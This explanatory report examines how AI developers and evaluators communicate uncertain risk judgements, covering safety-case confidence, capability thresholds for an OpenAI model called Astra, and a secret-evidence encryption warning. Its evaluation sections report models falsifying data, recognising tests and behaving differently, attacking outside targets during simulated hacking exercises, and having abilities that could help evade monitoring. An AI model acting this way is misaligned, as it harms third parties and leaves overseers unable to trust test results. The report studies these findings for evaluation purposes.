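Suppose a company argues that releasing a model carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. A reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the risk would be 10%.

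1. If the argument is sound, it contributes 95% × 0.1%, or 0.095%.
2. If it is unsound, it contributes 5% × 10%, or 0.5%.
3. The total risk is 0.595%, or about 0.6%.

This is six times the company's figure, and most of it comes from the possibility of a mistake in the argument. If the company refined its argument until it gave a risk of 0.01%, the total would fall only to about 0.51%. Halving the chance that the argument is unsound would lower the total further, to about 0.35%.

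The 10% is the weakest estimate, since it is hard to say how dangerous something is if the best argument about it fails. If it were 1%, the total would be under 0.15%. Ord and colleagues admit that this term is the hardest to estimate, but think that even a crude guess is better than leaving it out, which amounts to setting it at zero.

Serious mistakes happen even in careful work. In 1954 American physicists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Physicists also argued that a collider in New York State was safe because natural collisions of the same kind had not destroyed the Earth or the Moon. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers noticed a gap in this argument. If such a collision had destroyed the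 Earth, nobody would be around to observe it. They repaired the argument and still found the risk to be tiny, so a flawed argument for safety doesn't mean that the thing is dangerous.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist once spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ (a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one) that a later collider would create a disastrous black hole. The chance that somebody has made a mistake is always far greater than this, so we can learn almost nothing about the real risk from such a number.

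Critics worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no more reason to expect disaster from dropping the pencil than from holding on to it. The same reasoning can also lower an alarming estimate. Suppose someone argues that a catastrophe is 90% likely. If there is a 40% chance that the argument is unsound, and the risk would be 5% in that case, the overall risk is 56%.

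The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. The safety analysis for the later collider, at CERN near Geneva, argued that black holes should decay and that any stable ones should be harmless. It then gave evidence from old stars that stable black holes would grow too slowly to matter. An AI company could argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and that the company's safeguards would stop the model from using the ability even if it had it. But the second argument adds little if both rely on tests that the model can recognise.

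### Getting a number when nobody can run the test

A figure such as the 5% above has to come from somebody's judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers often have to derive probabilities from experts' qualitative assessments, and can't avoid it when doing nothing is itself one of the choices. Engineers who feared a disaster before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 had no large set of trials to draw on either.

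Structured elicitation makes such judgements more useful. In the Delphi method, experts first give their estimates separately, so that nobody follows the most senior person. They then see one another's anonymised figures and reasons, and may revise their own. The organiser reports the spread as well as the median, so readers can see the range of reasonable opinion.

It also helps to ask for conditional forecasts, which estimate the chance of one event if another happens first. Nobody can test directly whether AI will cause an epidemic, but researchers can test whether a model has reached a stated level of skill. Experts can estimate the risk of an epidemic with and without that skill, and decision-makers can then watch for models that reach it.

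In a study published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. With safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, it fell back to about 0.4%.

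Most of the specialists expected that no model would reach that skill until after 2030. By the time the study appeared, further testing indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in April 2025. The safeguards that several companies added that year cover part of what the specialists had in mind.

The specialists' mistake about timing is a reason to be cautious about their other figures, but the conditional forecast was still useful. A minister who had read it would have known that the specialists thought the yearly risk was now about five times higher unless someone added safeguards. Experience won't soon show whether 1.5% was right, because a few years without such an epidemic would barely favour either figure. The chance of a year without one is 99.7% if the true risk is 0.3% and 98.5% if it is 1.5%.

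### Conveying confidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how confident a reader should be in such an argument. It uses a small part of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks, made up of seven components that all had to hold. Being 95% confident in that part required 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With 95% confidence in each component, confidence in that part would fall to about 70%.

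Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify 99.3% confidence in claims that involve judgements about the future, and a complete safety case would have many more components. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the argument fails if any of them does, so a case with several separate lines of support could do better. They still think it is worth trying to put numbers on confidence, because the attempt shows which doubts matter most.

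They want people from outside the company to look for flaws, since developers have blind spots about their own systems. They also had AI language models play the experts in a Delphi exercise to make the numbers easier to reproduce, because outsiders can rerun a panel of models more easily than a panel of people. But language models trained on similar text may share the same errors, and their agreement would then be weak evidence.

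The executives who decide on a release may have little technical background, and Barrett and colleagues recommend showing them confidence visually where possible instead of in text. A diagram of the seven components could show an executive that six are well supported and one is based on a guess, which the phrase "95% confident" would not show. Text can also work if it is specific. The officials at the National War College responded sensibly to a single sentence stating how good the evidence was, how far the analysts disagreed and whether more work could change the estimate.

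## What do AI companies and evaluators say when their tests cannot settle the matter?

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used before, although it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. The company's policy requires these safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that passes its threshold for helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy also requires them for any model that the company has not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" that threshold, which covered Opus 4.

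The announcement contained no test scores. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, went further in an interview for *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*, saying that Opus 4 had done better than earlier models at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons. He said someone could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". A minister who read only the announcement would have been less worried than one who read the interview.

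Anthropic added filters that check requests and answers in real time, and more than 100 security controls to stop anyone stealing the model. It said it might remove or adjust these protections if more testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had judged that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them.

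Two months later OpenAI made a similar choice about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks by itself. OpenAI treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the label for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but said there was no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. It trained the model to refuse suspicious requests and set up systems to flag others for expert review. Boaz Barak of OpenAI said he could not be sure the model was dangerous but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without such measures, according to Fortune (2025).

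The test results do not fully explain the timing of the High label. An outside analysis, *ChatGPT Agent*, found that the model performed about as well on OpenAI's tests as earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had released in April without the label. The agent's new tools may have led OpenAI to apply it, or perhaps OpenAI should have applied it in April.

Google DeepMind allows for uncertainty by setting an alert threshold below each dangerous level of ability. The alert is meant to flag a model that could reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. In 2025, its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company did not conclude that either model had reached the dangerous level, but it stepped up testing and safeguards. This approach fails if a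 model improves so much between tests that it passes both levels at once.

### OpenAI's Astra: from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" in an unreleased model called Astra. It had reached this conclusion only the night before. A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold in two ways:

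1. It finds and exploits previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help.
2. It devises and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI gave no scores and no likelihood, but it immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, but by the next day iClarified had published the headline *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (2026).

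On 1 September, OpenAI reached a firmer judgement, writing in *Path to Astra* (2026) that "[w]e now believe Astra meets" the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data had included some of those flaws, so it built a new test from 20 that had been disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on the new test than OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days in the process.

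OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's experts then gave Astra a widely used browser and the core of an operating system to attack, and supervised it without offering any ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

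These findings cover only two targets, while the threshold concerns "many" systems, so "believe" is a fair word for the inference. The same card also includes contrary evidence from Irregular, an outside security company. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra failed all seven of the hardest challenges. The results may differ because the two groups meant different things by "hardened", or because OpenAI got more out of the model by letting it run up to 64 helper agents at once.

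"Critical" describes what the model can do, not how likely it is to cause harm. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra represented a "critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI held that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it released Astra on 3 September with the most advanced cyber abilities limited to selected testers. A reader who took "critical" as a measure of risk would struggle to understand why OpenAI released the model.

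### Astra's biology results

OpenAI was less sure about biology. It used four tests of laboratory knowledge to decide whether Astra should count as High, and set a pass mark for each based on human experts' scores. Astra is trained to refuse some dangerous questions, so OpenAI also calculated its score with every refusal counted as correct.

| Test | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
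|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems (322 questions) | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published lab procedures (108 questions) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice (60 questions) | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra passed three of the four, and OpenAI concluded that it should be "precautionarily treated as High". The third result depends on how refusals are counted. Astra scored 63.33% if they count as failures, which is well below the mark, and 90% if they count as correct. On 60 questions, those scores correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers, so Astra refused 16. Leaving out the refused questions gives 38 of 44, or about 86%, which is still a pass.

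OpenAI then asked whether Astra had reached Critical in biology, which would mean helping an expert create a new kind of threat or doing the whole job without people. Astra scored below the pass mark on all four tests for this, and OpenAI concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical. The tests alone cannot support so firm a conclusion, because OpenAI says elsewhere in the card that its evaluations are "a lower bound on potential capabilities". It also acknowledges that choosing pass marks for three of these tests was difficult, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Two of the misses were wide, which gives the conclusion some support. On predicting which coronaviruses could enter cells, Astra scored 0.42 against a mark of 0.75. It came closest to passing on a test of designing a harmless virus used in gene therapy, where it scored 0.528 against a mark of 0.600.

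### Why the tests leave doubt

The browser experiment shows how much a test result can depend on how long the testers keep trying. If the experts had stopped after 24 hours, they would have recorded that Astra could not break into the browser. This is an example of the elicitation gap, which is sometimes small. OpenAI also tested a version of Astra trained not to refuse. That version scored 0.45 on the coronavirus test, slightly higher than the ordinary model, and 0.35 on a test of protein function, slightly lower than the ordinary model's 0.40.

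Many of the tests have also become too easy for the models. OpenAI has retired the two it used to decide whether a model was High in cybersecurity, and is considering retiring two of the four in the table above. Once nearly every model passes a test, another pass gives no reason to think that the latest model is more dangerous than the previous one. Replacement tests are new, so nobody has much experience interpreting their scores. Older tests can also contain unnoticed mistakes. In one biology test, models had to find the working proteins in a group without being told how many there were, but a label contained "single_true", and some early versions of the model worked out from it that there was only one.

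The most direct evidence would come from an uplift study, in which researchers give one group of novices the model and another group only the internet, then compare how well they do in a laboratory. OpenAI says such studies might still change its view that Astra should count as High, but it released the model without waiting for them. Uplift studies take much longer than putting questions to a model, and small ones give imprecise results. If each group has 20 people, and four succeed without the model and eight with it, the success rate doubles from 20% to 40%. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 percentage points worse with the model to 48 points better. By the time researchers finish a study large enough to narrow that range, the company may well have replaced the model.

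A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, and larger samples do not remove this doubt. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. The model mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. When Astra was allowed to reason for as long as possible, the figure was 50.6%. Astra may have recognised more tests than it mentioned, and it may not have changed its behaviour in all the tests it recognised.

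### What outside evaluators vouch for

In Apollo's main result, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated task, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Few evaluators qualify their own good results as plainly as Apollo then did. It warned that because of evaluation awareness and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

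The UK AI Security Institute had the opposite problem, a bad result that might be less alarming than it looked. It put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by inserting malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that it is in one, the institute wrote, the tests would be "notably weaker evidence" about its behaviour in the real world.

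The institute then warned that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly decided that parts of their surroundings were simulated and had gone on to attack real systems. It is running further experiments to find out how much this belief affects Astra's behaviour. A minister could use this account because it contains a count, a reason to doubt the count and a plan for settling the question. Separate tests found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but the institute said it had not tested whether Astra actually evades monitors.

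Readers learn much less when a company summarises an evaluator's findings. In the summary of its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that testing by METR, an independent evaluator, had "produced findings consistent with this assessment". The assessment concerned the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's wording would fit whether the testers looked hard and found no problem or could not have found one in the time they had.

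### "Low" and "very low"

Anthropic grades some dangers in words, including alignment risk, the risk that a model causes a catastrophe by pursuing aims its developers did not intend. On 25 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had called this risk "low" when the body of the card called it "very low". In September the company rated the risk for its next models as "low rather than very low", explaining that incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

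So the same change of wording was a mistake in one document and a warning in another. Neither term is on the American or British scale of likelihood, and the sentence announcing the September change gives no number, so a board cannot tell whether the risk has doubled or risen a hundredfold. The explanation also mixes likelihood with confidence. That can be legitimate, because doubt about an argument for safety can raise the estimate of a very small risk, as Ord and colleagues showed. But a reader would want to know whether Anthropic had found new evidence of danger or had become less confident in its earlier evidence of safety.

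Anthropic explains its reasoning in more detail in its August risk report. It claims that severe, pervasive misalignment it has failed to notice is "very unlikely", and bases this on four narrower arguments. It thinks two of them make the problem "unlikely" and the other two make it only "somewhat unlikely".

1. Experience with earlier Anthropic models (unlikely).
2. Experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour (somewhat unlikely).
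3. A review of how the company trained these particular models (somewhat unlikely).
4. Tests of the models' alignment (unlikely).

These individually weak arguments add up to a strong one only if they do not share a flaw. The fourth would be weaker if the models recognised the tests, and the first might be too, if the company misjudged its earlier models for the same reason. The third looks more independent because it concerns what the developers did. The report also has a section on its limitations and a review of the whole assessment by Claude. The review may catch errors, but it is hardly independent, since Claude is the model family under assessment.

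### Four questions for each document

The table compares the main statements of judgement by four standards from intelligence work: whether the writers state a likelihood, say how confident they are, explain what would change their minds and record any disagreement.

| Statement | Likelihood | Confidence | What would change it | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | None | "Not yet determined" | Further tests, after which it might lift the protections | None |
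| OpenAI on ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | None | No "definitive evidence" | Not stated | None |
| OpenAI on Astra and cyber, 7 August 2026 | None | "Preliminary" results | More testing, including by government agencies | None |
| OpenAI on Astra and cyber, 3 September 2026 | None ("we believe") | No rating, but detailed evidence | Not stated | Irregular's less alarming result |
| OpenAI on Astra and biology, 3 September 2026 | None | "Precautionarily" | Laboratory uplift studies | None |
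| Anthropic on hidden misalignment, August 2026 | In words, such as "very unlikely" | A list of limitations | Signs that a listed limitation is real | A review by Claude |
| Anthropic on alignment risk, September 2026 | "Low" | "Increased uncertainty" | Recent incidents had already changed it | None |
| UK AI Security Institute on Astra, September 2026 | Counts from simulations only | Limits explained | Follow-up experiments | None |

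None of the statements includes a numerical estimate of the danger. OpenAI reports a quiz score of 63.33% but doesn't give even a wide range for the chance that Astra could help a novice make a weapon. The companies have no base rate, but their staff must have a rough idea of the odds, since they decided that the danger justified expensive safeguards.

The documents are better at explaining what would change the judgement, though most name a kind of evidence without specifying what result would be enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) helps a little by listing the tests used to judge each threshold separately from tests that are only "informational", so readers can see which results could have changed the decision.

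The biggest gap in what companies report is dissent. OpenAI mentions that an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation before Astra's release and that the company's leaders then decided, but it does not say in that passage whether any member disagreed. Even the flawed Iraq estimate of 2002 printed the State Department's objection. Everyone at OpenAI may have agreed, but an outsider cannot tell. Most open disagreement comes from people outside the companies. For example, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, headed a section on one of Anthropic's risk judgements "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

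A summary can also omit the caveats in a long document. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short version of the Astra findings for general readers, lists seven things to know about the launch, none of which concerns biology. It calls Astra "better aligned" than Sol without mentioning evaluation awareness or Apollo's warning. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the full card to stress that an absence of failures in its tests "does not establish reliability across settings", a caveat that an executive who read the overview on launch day would not have seen.

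### Caution or formula?

Supporters consider phrases such as "cannot rule out" honest. *Risky Business*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised OpenAI for classing ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. In their view, the company admitted what it did not know and adopted safeguards anyway, rather than claiming a certainty it lacked or keeping quiet until it had proof. Whether the early safeguards were worthwhile is a separate question.

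A sceptic can object that fourteen months after ChatGPT agent's release, decision-makers still could not learn from the High label whether these models can help a novice. The system card for GPT-5, released a month after ChatGPT agent, repeated the sentence about lacking definitive evidence almost word for word. In July 2026, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said OpenAI was "treating" three more models as High in biology, including its cheapest. In September OpenAI did the same for Astra, again as a precaution. The sceptic can add that if every test gives only a lower bound, OpenAI can never strictly rule anything out, and could truthfully say so about any model.

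People are also puzzled by the difference between a model reaching a threshold and being treated as if it had. A reader commenting on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was "slightly confused" about how Anthropic told the two apart. The distinction makes little difference to users, because the safeguards are the same, but it matters a great deal to a government trying to judge how dangerous the models are.

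The companies do not apply such labels to everything, so a change in a rating is informative, which counts against the harshest version of the sceptic's case. OpenAI rated Sol below Critical in cybersecurity. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that in November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for the ability to improve AI systems but rated its sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, below that level.

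How informative "cannot rule out" is seems to depend mostly on whether anyone can run a decisive test. In cybersecurity, OpenAI could test Astra on a real browser in a laboratory, and the company replaced "cannot rule out" with "meets" after 25 days. Biology has no equivalent experiment, and uplift studies on safer tasks lag behind the models. A company can therefore sincerely repeat the same warning about biology with every release, and a minister cannot tell from the wording whether the danger has grown.

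## How can a warning be believed when its evidence has to stay secret?

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, told the owners of the country's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up replacing their encryption. It said AI companies had made discoveries that weakened some encryption already in use. It did not say which algorithms were weak, how weak they were or what an attack would cost. Publishing the details could help spies and criminals until defenders finished upgrading, which may take years. Almost everyone who received the warning therefore had to decide how far to trust the few people who had seen the evidence.

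### The warnings, day by day

According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), AI models had been solving famous mathematical problems, and in late November rumours spread that they were close to settling P versus NP. This is the question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. Encryption depends on problems that are easy to check but hard to solve, so a fast general method for solving them would defeat most of it.

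On 30 November Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. Its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had shown the results beforehand to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers. The company said the results had no practical consequences but lowered its long-term confidence in this kind of mathematics. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin wrote in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that an attacker would need a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe".

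On Wednesday 2 December the NSA called for an immediate transition, writing that the companies' discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computing, presented a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in a calmer joint statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly backed the faster transition that night. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes Edoardo Persichetti, who has done research in mathematical cryptography, as saying that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

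On Thursday Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was "new" and "valid" but said it posed no immediate threat, as Constantin reported. That evening the US standards institute, NIST (2026), said it had assessed the research reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST's statement seems to refer to the published lattice papers and does not mention the secret findings.

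On Saturday 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the NSA had been referring to their discoveries. They said that the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics and had nothing to do with the lattice papers. A US official told Caputo and colleagues, "The world is not ending." The next day *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the companies and the government had been discussing the problem since the summer, and that the NSA had gone public sooner than the companies expected. It also reported that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

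### What readers did without the evidence

Some experts tried to infer the reasons behind the NSA's advice. Valsorda (2026) published his explanation, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the same day. Most web encryption relies on either RSA, which dates from the 1970s, or the newer elliptic curves. The NSA had told organisations to look for unapproved algorithms, including every elliptic curve except two large ones. The list therefore covered P-256, a very common smaller curve, without naming it, but left out RSA. The NSA hadn't mentioned a breakthrough in building quantum computers, so Valsorda thought the attack must run on ordinary computers. He concluded that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

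The reasoning is careful, but the list is weaker evidence than it looks. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA did not call the listed algorithms broken and doesn't approve any of them for national security systems anyway, so it might well have published the same list if the discovery had concerned something else. A better clue is that the agency now accepts a widely available method combining an old algorithm with a new one, which Valsorda says goes against all its previous recommendations. That suggests the NSA is in a hurry, but it doesn't show which algorithm is the cause.

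Other people with some standing in the field offered their own readings.

| Who | What they said |
|---|---|
| Matthew Prince, head of Cloudflare | Assume that RSA and elliptic curves are both affected |
| Filippo Valsorda, maintainer of a widely used cryptography library | 256-bit curves are probably weak; RSA might do as a stopgap |
| Bruce Schneier, security writer | A reliable source said P-256 was "broken", in the cryptographers' sense |
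| Steven Bellovin | Some curves are no longer strong enough; there is no sign of progress against RSA |
| Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA | People are reading too much into the advisories |

Prince had been briefed and wrote "Do not ignore this", but according to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026), he then retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines. Schneier had a source, Valsorda was working from the public text, and Bellovin relied partly on Valsorda. Three of the five point to weak curves, but those three may be relying on only two pieces of evidence, the NSA's list and a leak.

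The word "broken" added to the confusion. Cryptographers use it when an attack needs clearly less work than it should, even if nobody could carry the attack out. Breaking P-256 should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. An attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be about 268 million times faster, so cryptographers would call the curve broken, but no existing computer could carry out the attack. So Schneier's source and VandeHei's could both be right.

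Investors reacted before they had the details. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Selling bitcoin made some sense because it uses a 256-bit elliptic curve, but a falling price is evidence only of what traders feared. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that, within hours of the government's warning, 50 bitcoins were moved to newer address formats from each of four wallets untouched since the currency's first year.

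Some readers connected the wrong events. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented the NSA's call as following Anthropic's lattice papers, which had cast some doubt on the new standards. Anyone who accepted that connection could have concluded that the new algorithms were the weak ones and that keeping the old ones was safer, which is the opposite of what the NSA wanted. The agency could have prevented this mistake, while revealing very little, with one sentence saying that the lattice papers were a separate matter.

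The secrecy also worked unevenly, because a foreign intelligence service could draw Valsorda's conclusion as fast as he did, but the person who runs a hospital's computers probably could not. That is a fair argument for naming the algorithms. But attackers who have only an inference remain unsure, and official confirmation would show them exactly where to look. Which argument is stronger depends on how hard the attack is to rediscover, and only people with access to the evidence can judge that.

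### Did the two American statements conflict?

The wording changed slightly each time an official body or company described the threat.

| Who | Main audience | Threat | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, 2 December | Owners, operators and vendors of national security systems | "Significant", alongside quantum computing | How soon, and how much of it comes from AI |
| ONCD, NSA and CISA, 2 December | Industry and the public | Not "immediate and widespread" | Whether a few targets are in danger now |
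| NCSC, 3 December | The press | Not immediate | When that might change |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | The public | Not immediate "to the public" | Whether governments are in danger now |

The two statements of 2 December are compatible, because a threat can be significant for some people without being immediate for everyone. Spies can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them when an attack becomes practical. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule of thumb is therefore that the time needed to replace the encryption, plus the time a message must stay secret afterwards, has to be shorter than the time until the attack works.

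Suppose that a practical attack is ten years away and that replacing the encryption takes three.

1. A shop's payment records have to stay secret for five years. 3 + 5 = 8, which is less than 10, so they are safe.
2. A diplomatic message has to stay secret for 75 years. 3 + 75 = 78, so spies will be able to read it for most of that time.

Bellovin makes the same point about the NSA, which has secrets to keep for 75 years or more, while he isn't worried about who might read his shopping history by then. But the calculation also depends on how far away the attack is, and neither statement gave even a rough range for that. If the attack were one year away instead of ten, the shop would be at risk too. A range such as "more than five years for an attacker without a government's resources" would have been far more informative than "not immediate" while revealing little about the method.

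Saying that the threat is not "immediate and widespread" is also ambiguous, because it could still be one or the other. Valsorda thought the wording might mean that an attack was already barely practical but too expensive for most organisations. An ordinary reader would more likely conclude that there was nothing to worry about yet.

The agencies' statements were therefore consistent, but they were easy to misread as contradictory because they appeared in separate texts and neither text explained how it related to the other. Otto quoted "immediate and widespread" and "significant threat" in consecutive paragraphs, as if both came from the same release. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reported that experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should move quickly anyway. Richard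 Horne, the head of the NCSC, did better by addressing both audiences in one statement. He told organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, and recommended a "measured approach" for most others.

### HAWK and AES, where outsiders could check

Five months earlier Anthropic had been able to publish its evidence. HAWK, the proposed signature scheme, had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found a better attack in about 60 hours. The attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published a paper in July with demonstration code, so sceptics could run the attack themselves.

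The result on AES was harder to check. It made the best known attack on a weakened version of the cipher, with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10, 200 to 800 times faster. Nobody can run the attack, because the attacker would first have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so people have to check the mathematics instead. The model took a week to find the attack, and two Anthropic researchers, who weren't cryptographers, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

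Publishing evidence therefore doesn't settle a dispute immediately, and a minister who demanded the full details of the December discoveries might still have had to wait weeks for experts to agree. But it lets people with no loyalty to the company look for mistakes. Anthropic could publish its evidence in July because nobody was using HAWK or the weakened AES. In the same post, it said researchers should consider what to do if a model found weaknesses with an immediate effect on the real world.

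### The American and British disclosures about Ukraine

The United States and Britain faced a similar problem before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. They had secret intelligence about Russian plans, and they released an unusual amount of what they had concluded from it.

In early December 2021 the Washington Post published an American assessment, with satellite photographs, that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In January American officials said Russia had placed operatives in eastern Ukraine to stage a pretext for war. Britain named a former Ukrainian member of parliament whom Moscow was considering to lead a pro-Russian government. A week before the invasion, the British defence ministry published a map of possible attack routes, including one towards Kyiv.

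The governments released their conclusions but rarely their sources. Commercial satellite images let anyone check the number of troops, but outsiders could not check what President Vladimir Putin intended. On 3 February, State Department spokesman Ned Price said Russia was planning to film a fake attack using actors. When Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked for the evidence, Price answered that his own statement was the declassified information. Lee replied that he remembered the claims about Iraq's weapons.

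Others doubted the warnings for different reasons. France's chief of defence staff, Thierry Burkhard, said afterwards that French intelligence had thought Russia would lose too much by conquering Ukraine and would choose another option. Germany's head of foreign intelligence was in Kyiv when the attack began and had to be evacuated by road. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting the economy, and publicly asked anyone with proof to share it.

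More published evidence might have persuaded Lee. It would probably have done less to persuade the French, who, like other NATO allies, had received private American briefings since November. They largely accepted that the troops were there but disagreed about what Putin would do with them. Israeli analysts had reasoned in much the same way about Egypt in 1973. Zelensky's difficulty was that acting on the warning would do damage whether or not it was true.

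American officials knew that Iraq had damaged their credibility. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, acknowledged the doubts at the United Nations on 17 February 2022, but said he had come to prevent a war, not to start one. The difference matters because in 2003 the government had used secret intelligence to justify an invasion, while this time it was asking for preparations and sanctions and had ruled out sending troops to fight in Ukraine.

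The invasion settled the argument within weeks. Newspapers had reported 16 February as a possible date. When no attack came that day, the sceptics seemed to be right, but Russia invaded eight days later. The disclosures did not stop the war, though they may have made Russia's pretexts less convincing.

The encryption warning differs from the invasion warning in two ways. A mathematical weakness either exists or doesn't, whereas Putin could have called off the invasion and made a correct warning look false. But the companies may never be publicly shown to be right, because spies who learn to read other people's messages try to keep that secret.

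### Substitutes for open proof

When evidence has to stay secret, the most obvious substitute is confirmation by someone who has seen it. The NCSC gave its confirmation on 3 December, and this carried some weight because an agency would be embarrassed to retract a one-word verdict like "valid". But the NSA had briefed the NCSC, and the public doesn't know whether British cryptographers worked through the mathematics or accepted the American account. If they accepted it, the NCSC's confirmation isn't independent of the NSA's.

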